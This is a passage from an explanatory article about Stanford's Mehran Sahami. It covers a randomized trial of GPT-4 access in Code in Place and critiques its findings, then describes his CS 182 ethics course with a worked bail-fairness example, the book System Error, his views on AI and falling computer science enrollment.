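Code in Place is also large enough for experiments that an ordinary class could not support. In 2023 a team of nine, including Piech and Sahami, tested the effect of offering students a chatbot (Nie, Chandak et al., 2024, *The GPT Surprise*). The experiment included the 5,831 students, from 146 countries, who were still active after the first week. The team randomly selected 3,581 of them to get access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, through a page on the course site. The other 2,250 did not get access. Students with access received an e-mail about it in week four, and a short handout explained the chatbot's benefits and risks. Nine days later, all the students could take an optional exam.

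Only 510 students, 14.2% of those with access, used the chatbot before the exam. Yet exam participation was lower across the whole group with access, at 44.1% compared with 48.4% in the control group. The 4.3-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 6.9 points and remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 15 tests. Completion of the week-six homework was also 4.6 points lower. This was a surprise because other new features in the course, advertised in the same way, had increased engagement.

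In the poorest countries the pattern was reversed, and 42.3% of students with access took the exam, compared with 27.5% of those without. But this group had only 180 students, and the difference was not significant after the correction.

Nie and colleagues also estimated that using the chatbot raised exam scores. They could not simply compare users with everyone else, because the users had already been attending more sections and were probably keener. Instead, they took the difference between the two randomized groups and attributed all of it to the students who used the chatbot:

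effect on users = difference in average score between the groups / share who used the chatbot

Among students who took the exam, those with access to the chatbot scored 0.91 points higher out of 100, and about 20% of them had used it. Dividing 0.91 by 0.20 gives a gain of about 4.5 points per user. When the researchers used a machine learning model to fill in scores for students who skipped the exam, the estimate rose to 6.9 points.

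The evidence for this result is much weaker than the evidence for the drop in engagement. The 90% confidence interval for the larger estimate runs from 0.3 to 14.1 points, and the gain was not significant after the correction. The missing scores are an even bigger problem. Randomization made the two groups alike at the start, but the offer of a chatbot then changed who took the exam. If the offer mainly discouraged weaker students from taking it, the remaining students would score higher on average even if the chatbot had taught them nothing. A model can estimate the missing scores only by assuming that students who skipped the exam would have scored like similar students who took it.

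The calculation also assumes that the offer affected scores only through use of the chatbot. The researchers considered this reasonable, but their own first result, a drop in exam participation of about 154 students, makes it doubtful. If all of those students had used the chatbot, about 93% of its users would otherwise have taken the exam, almost twice the rate in the control group. It is far more likely that the offer discouraged many students who never opened the chatbot. Some of them also did less homework, which could easily have affected their scores.

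The cause of the drop is unclear. Nie and colleagues suggest that the offer may have made students worry about programming jobs, that many may have distrusted AI, or that they may have been discouraged by how easily a machine could code. Some may have left to learn from ChatGPT directly, in which case the lower engagement would not mean that they learned less. The evidence for the jobs explanation is thin. Among students with access, 43.4% of those who wanted a programming job took the exam, compared with 44.7% of the others, and there is no matching figure for the control group.

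Piech told Burks about two randomized trials in Code in Place, which Burks dates to around 2024. In the trials, ten minutes with a human teacher raised the share of students who completed the course by 10 percentage points, while access to a chatbot lowered it by 3. The team still allows AI in Code in Place X, a faster version of the course announced in 2026. Students may use it on their assignments however they like, but they must answer a section leader's questions live each week. Sahami and Piech teach another new course, Probability in AI, which uses volunteer teachers and requires little more mathematics than the equation of a straight line.

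## The ethics course, System Error and his views on AI

Sahami also teaches students to think about how their programs affect other people in CS 182, Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change. He created the course with Rob Reich, a moral philosopher; Jeremy Weinstein, a political scientist who works on public policy; and Hilary Cohen, a research fellow. Lesiv (2018) notes in *CS + Ethics* that The New York Times pictured the four early that year in a story about how computer science departments had neglected ethics. In *CS182*, their syllabus for winter 2025–26, Reich and Sahami (2026) trace Stanford's teaching of the subject back to courses that Terry Winograd and Helen Nissenbaum taught in the 1980s.

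*CS 182*, Reich and Sahami's slides for the course's opening lecture, includes Sahami's reasons for teaching it. In industry he saw programmers make decisions with social consequences, such as how to rank search results or what a learning algorithm should optimize, often without noticing those consequences. His own research involved such decisions. The junk-mail filter's 99.9% threshold reflects a judgment about how bad it is to lose a message, and the Orkut experiment measured the success of recommendations by whether people visited and joined a community, which is easier to count than whether joining benefited them.

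### Three disciplines and four units

Sahami explained the course's design in an interview for Stanford University's *The Future of Everything*, which seems to date from 2019. Computer science covers how a technology works, philosophy covers which outcomes people should want and how to weigh values against each other, and public policy covers how to get those outcomes. The three professors wanted problems that students would face within ten years of graduating. They listed far too many on a whiteboard and kept four.

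The first unit covered decisions made by algorithms, such as who gets a loan or bail. The second covered data privacy, with facial recognition as a main example. San Francisco had just banned its public agencies from using the technology, while airlines were adopting it for boarding. Sahami thought airlines wanted it mainly for security, since it saved only a couple of minutes. But he pointed out that adding facial recognition to London's half a million cameras would show where most people outdoors were at any time.

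The third unit, on AI and autonomous systems, was mostly about self-driving cars, and students weighed safety against lost jobs. For one assignment, they wrote a memo on whether Stanford should switch to a fully autonomous fleet of campus vehicles, according to Stanford Engineering's *How the Computer Science Department is teaching ethics to its students*. The fourth unit covered the power of large platforms, with cases such as Twitter's ban of the broadcaster Alex Jones. Sahami noted that people who dislike Facebook's rules on speech can't vote out whoever wrote them.

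Professional writers helped prepare a case study for each unit. To discuss a case, 250 students sat in a large room at tables of eight to ten, worked through guiding questions and then shared their conclusions. The course also had small weekly sections, some taught jointly by a computer scientist and someone from the law school.

### Working through a case: bail

Suppose a program scores defendants as high or low risk, and a court jails the high-risk ones until trial. These invented numbers show what would happen in two groups of 100 people if the court released everyone:

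| Score and outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, would be rearrested | 30 | 12 |
| High risk, would not be rearrested | 20 | 8 |
| Low risk, would be rearrested | 10 | 16 |
| Low risk, would not be rearrested | 40 | 64 |

The score means the same thing in both groups, since 60% of high-risk people and 20% of low-risk people in each would be rearrested. But among people who would not be rearrested, the court jails 20 of 60 in group A (33%) and only 8 of 72 in group B (11%).

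The students' reading includes a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which reported a disparity of this kind between Black and white defendants in COMPAS, a commercial risk score. They can also read a proof by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan that better programming can't remove the conflict. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate, a score can't indicate the same risk in both groups and also produce both kinds of error equally often in each.

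The court could still equalize the rate at which it wrongly jails people. It could jail 20 more low-risk people from group B, 16 of whom would not have been rearrested. Or it could release 33 of the 50 high-risk people in group A, about 20 of whom would be rearrested.

A utilitarian adds up the harm on each side, while someone who starts from rights may object to jailing a harmless person whatever the total. The students also read about John Rawls's test of choosing rules without knowing which position in society you will have. The first remedy looks bad on that test because it makes the rates equal without helping anyone in group A. The second requires a real choice between freedom and safety.

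The policy questions are who should make that choice and what the alternative is. In 2020, California's voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment, and the class reads about the result. A biased score may still be fairer than a system that keeps people in jail because they can't afford bail. Judges can also overrule a score, so the students read a study of how judges in Kentucky used them. Weinstein told Stanford Engineering that who weighs such values, and how, is "a critical question of governance, politics and power".

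### Whether the course works

According to Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy and civil society, the course's founders wanted "a fundamental shift" in how students think about their role in technological change. In *Teaching Computer Ethics*, Reich, Sahami and colleagues (2020) call their method "deeply multidisciplinary".

Sahami said in the radio interview that some students had changed their career plans because of the course. This is encouraging, but it is a teacher's anecdote with no comparison group. CS 182 is one of several ways to meet a degree requirement, so students who choose it may already care more about ethics than other students.

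Goetze (2023) argues that interdisciplinary teaching, which combines subjects, suits the aims of computer ethics better than multidisciplinary teaching, which sets them side by side. It is reasonable to worry that CS 182 combines its subjects too little, because each professor lectures on his own field and students write separate technical, philosophical and policy assignments. The jointly taught sections and shared cases help, but students still have to do much of the combining themselves. Harvard instead had philosophers teach short ethics modules inside ordinary computer science courses. These modules can reach students who would never choose an ethics course, but they leave less time for each problem.

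### What it covers now

Reich and Sahami taught the course in winter 2025–26, and the syllabus does not list Weinstein. The units on algorithmic decisions, privacy and platforms remain, but a unit on frontier AI has replaced the one on autonomous systems. Stanford Law School's catalog entry for the course, *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change*, also lists generative AI as the fourth unit.

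In the new unit, students learn how AI systems improve with scale and consider jobs, national security and whether companies should release their models openly. One discussion covers OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Nearly all the required reading on generative AI dates from 2024 or earlier, which is old for such a fast-changing field, although the questions about release and liability are less dated than the examples.

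In the standard version of the course, the two programming assignments together make up 20% of the grade. The philosophy paper, group policy memo, final reflection and participation make up 20% each.

### The argument of System Error

The three professors also wrote a book for general readers, *System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot* (2021). Jordan writes in *Charting an Ethical Course for Technology's Future* that when the book came out, they were already teaching a version of the course to Silicon Valley professionals and offering materials to other universities. Aspen Ideas summarizes the book as a criticism of big tech's "obsession with optimization and efficiency".

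The argument starts with the claim that engineers optimize what they can measure, because a program needs a goal that a computer can calculate, such as clicks or minutes watched. The measured goal is sometimes a poor substitute for what people care about. This can be true even though measurement often improves decisions. For example, a bank that tracks who repays may treat applicants better than a manager who relies on instinct. The course reflects this benefit by including a guide to solving social problems with machine learning.

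The next premise is that the measure leaves out other values. An engineer might reply that you can simply add them. A social network could maximize

engagement − w × harm

where w is how much a unit of harm counts against a unit of engagement. Researchers do build values into systems in this way, and the course covers several of their methods. But someone still has to choose w, and no amount of data on users' behavior will reveal the right number. The spam filter's threshold depended on the same kind of choice.

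The third premise is that investors and market power spread the results. Investors reward growth, so companies pick measures that track it, and the largest companies then affect almost everyone. The course includes Milton Friedman's 1970 essay arguing that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. A defender of the companies could add that unhappy users can leave. This reply is stronger for search engines, which take a minute to switch, than for social networks, where leaving means leaving friends behind. Sahami pointed out that shareholders often can't do much either, because some companies' share structures give ordinary investors little say.

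Sahami has a personal stake in this part of the argument. He invests in venture capital funds and, according to his biography for the Bangalore Literature Festival, advises high-tech start-ups, so calling for more control over technology companies probably goes against his financial interests.

*System Error* concludes that democratic institutions should make choices between values. This doesn't follow from the first three premises alone, because legislatures might make even worse choices than companies do. Congress is slow and often understands little about technology. A WIRED article from the course's reading list blames this lack of understanding partly on Congress's decision to close its own technology advisory office. That suggests Congress could fix the problem, though it may never do so. Legislating on speech is harder still, because the US Constitution stops the government from banning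 much of what platforms remove.

A better defense of the conclusion is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, even if they sometimes choose badly. In *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change*, his and Reich's slides for the closing lecture in March 2026, Sahami makes the related point that computing affects many people who had no chance to help create it.

In the same lecture, Reich and Sahami address the objection that nobody can predict what a technology will do, so it is best to innovate and see. They say people can anticipate possible effects, measure actual ones and change them through design and policy. Their point about measuring is convincing, but anticipating effects is harder. The opening lecture, for example, quotes Ronald Reagan's prediction that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism.

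### His views on AI

In 2015 Sahami told Kang that driverless cars "don't have to be flawless, they just have to be better than people". He said that 100,000 fewer deaths would be a significant improvement. That is more than the yearly total of US road deaths, so he was presumably thinking of the whole world or several years. His main worry was that people might rely too much on a technology without understanding it well enough to cope when it fails. He also wanted policies to keep new technologies as safe as possible. His standard for driverless cars was mostly about deaths, but the unit he later taught on them gave more weight to other effects, especially on jobs.

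His part of the opening lecture for CS 182 is more critical of his own profession. He mentions a comparison between today's computer scientists and the physicists who realized the wider impact of their work after the Manhattan Project, and says that more technology is not a complete solution. On a slide headed "Being Well-Intentioned is Not Enough", he gives the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on more than 48 million papers and other scientific texts to help people write about science. Meta withdrew the public demo in November 2022 after a controversy.

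In the closing lecture in March 2026, he said that computing had arguably changed humanity more than anything else in recent decades. He listed effects including AI companionship and the future of meaningful work. He told students that they had gained great power and responsibility, and that "a little less arrogance wouldn't be a bad thing".

These lectures support regulation in general, but they don't give his position on particular AI laws. The syllabus includes questions about how to assess mandatory red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and legal liability for AI developers, but it doesn't answer them. The opening slides list SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as a possible policy without endorsing it, and neither lecture takes a position on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. Reich joined Governor Gavin Newsom's AI advisory group in October 2026 (Pinney,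 2026, *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group*), but that doesn't show what Sahami thinks.

Reich and Sahami write in the syllabus that generative AI offers "opportunities to support learning, but also opportunities to cheat". Students may not present its work as their own. Explaining why people should learn programming, Sahami told Kang in 2015 that the point of his introductory course was to solve problems by thinking precisely, with programming as the medium. If he is right, the course could keep much of its value when machines write the code, but he said this years before they could do it well.

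### The fall in enrollment

Students seem less sure that a computer science degree is worth it. Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14% (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Sahami told Bensen that there had always been "natural variation" in the number, and that "we've seen these kinds of cycles before".

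The national decline is harder to dismiss as variation at one university. *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that undergraduate enrollment in computer and information sciences at four-year institutions fell 3.6% in the year to fall 2025 and 8.4% in the year to spring 2026. Graduate enrollment fell 14% in the year to fall 2025. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports a larger drop of 11% in four-year computer science programs, from 232,539 students in 2024 to 206,442 in 2025. Both sources use figures from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, so the figures probably differ because they include different programs.

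Sahami has good reason to expect enrollment to move in cycles, because he redesigned Stanford's computer science major after the dot-com crash and watched enrollment recover. But in the radio interview he had called the boom "a sea change" when the host asked if it was a blip. Both views can be right if interest in computing stays high while the number of majors rises and falls.

The drop in degrees also may not yet reflect much of students' recent worry about AI, because most of Stanford's 2026 graduates probably chose their major around 2024. After the dot-com crash, students returned to computer science once there were jobs again. But many now fear that AI will do the work itself, and if they are right, a recovery in the technology industry may not bring them back.
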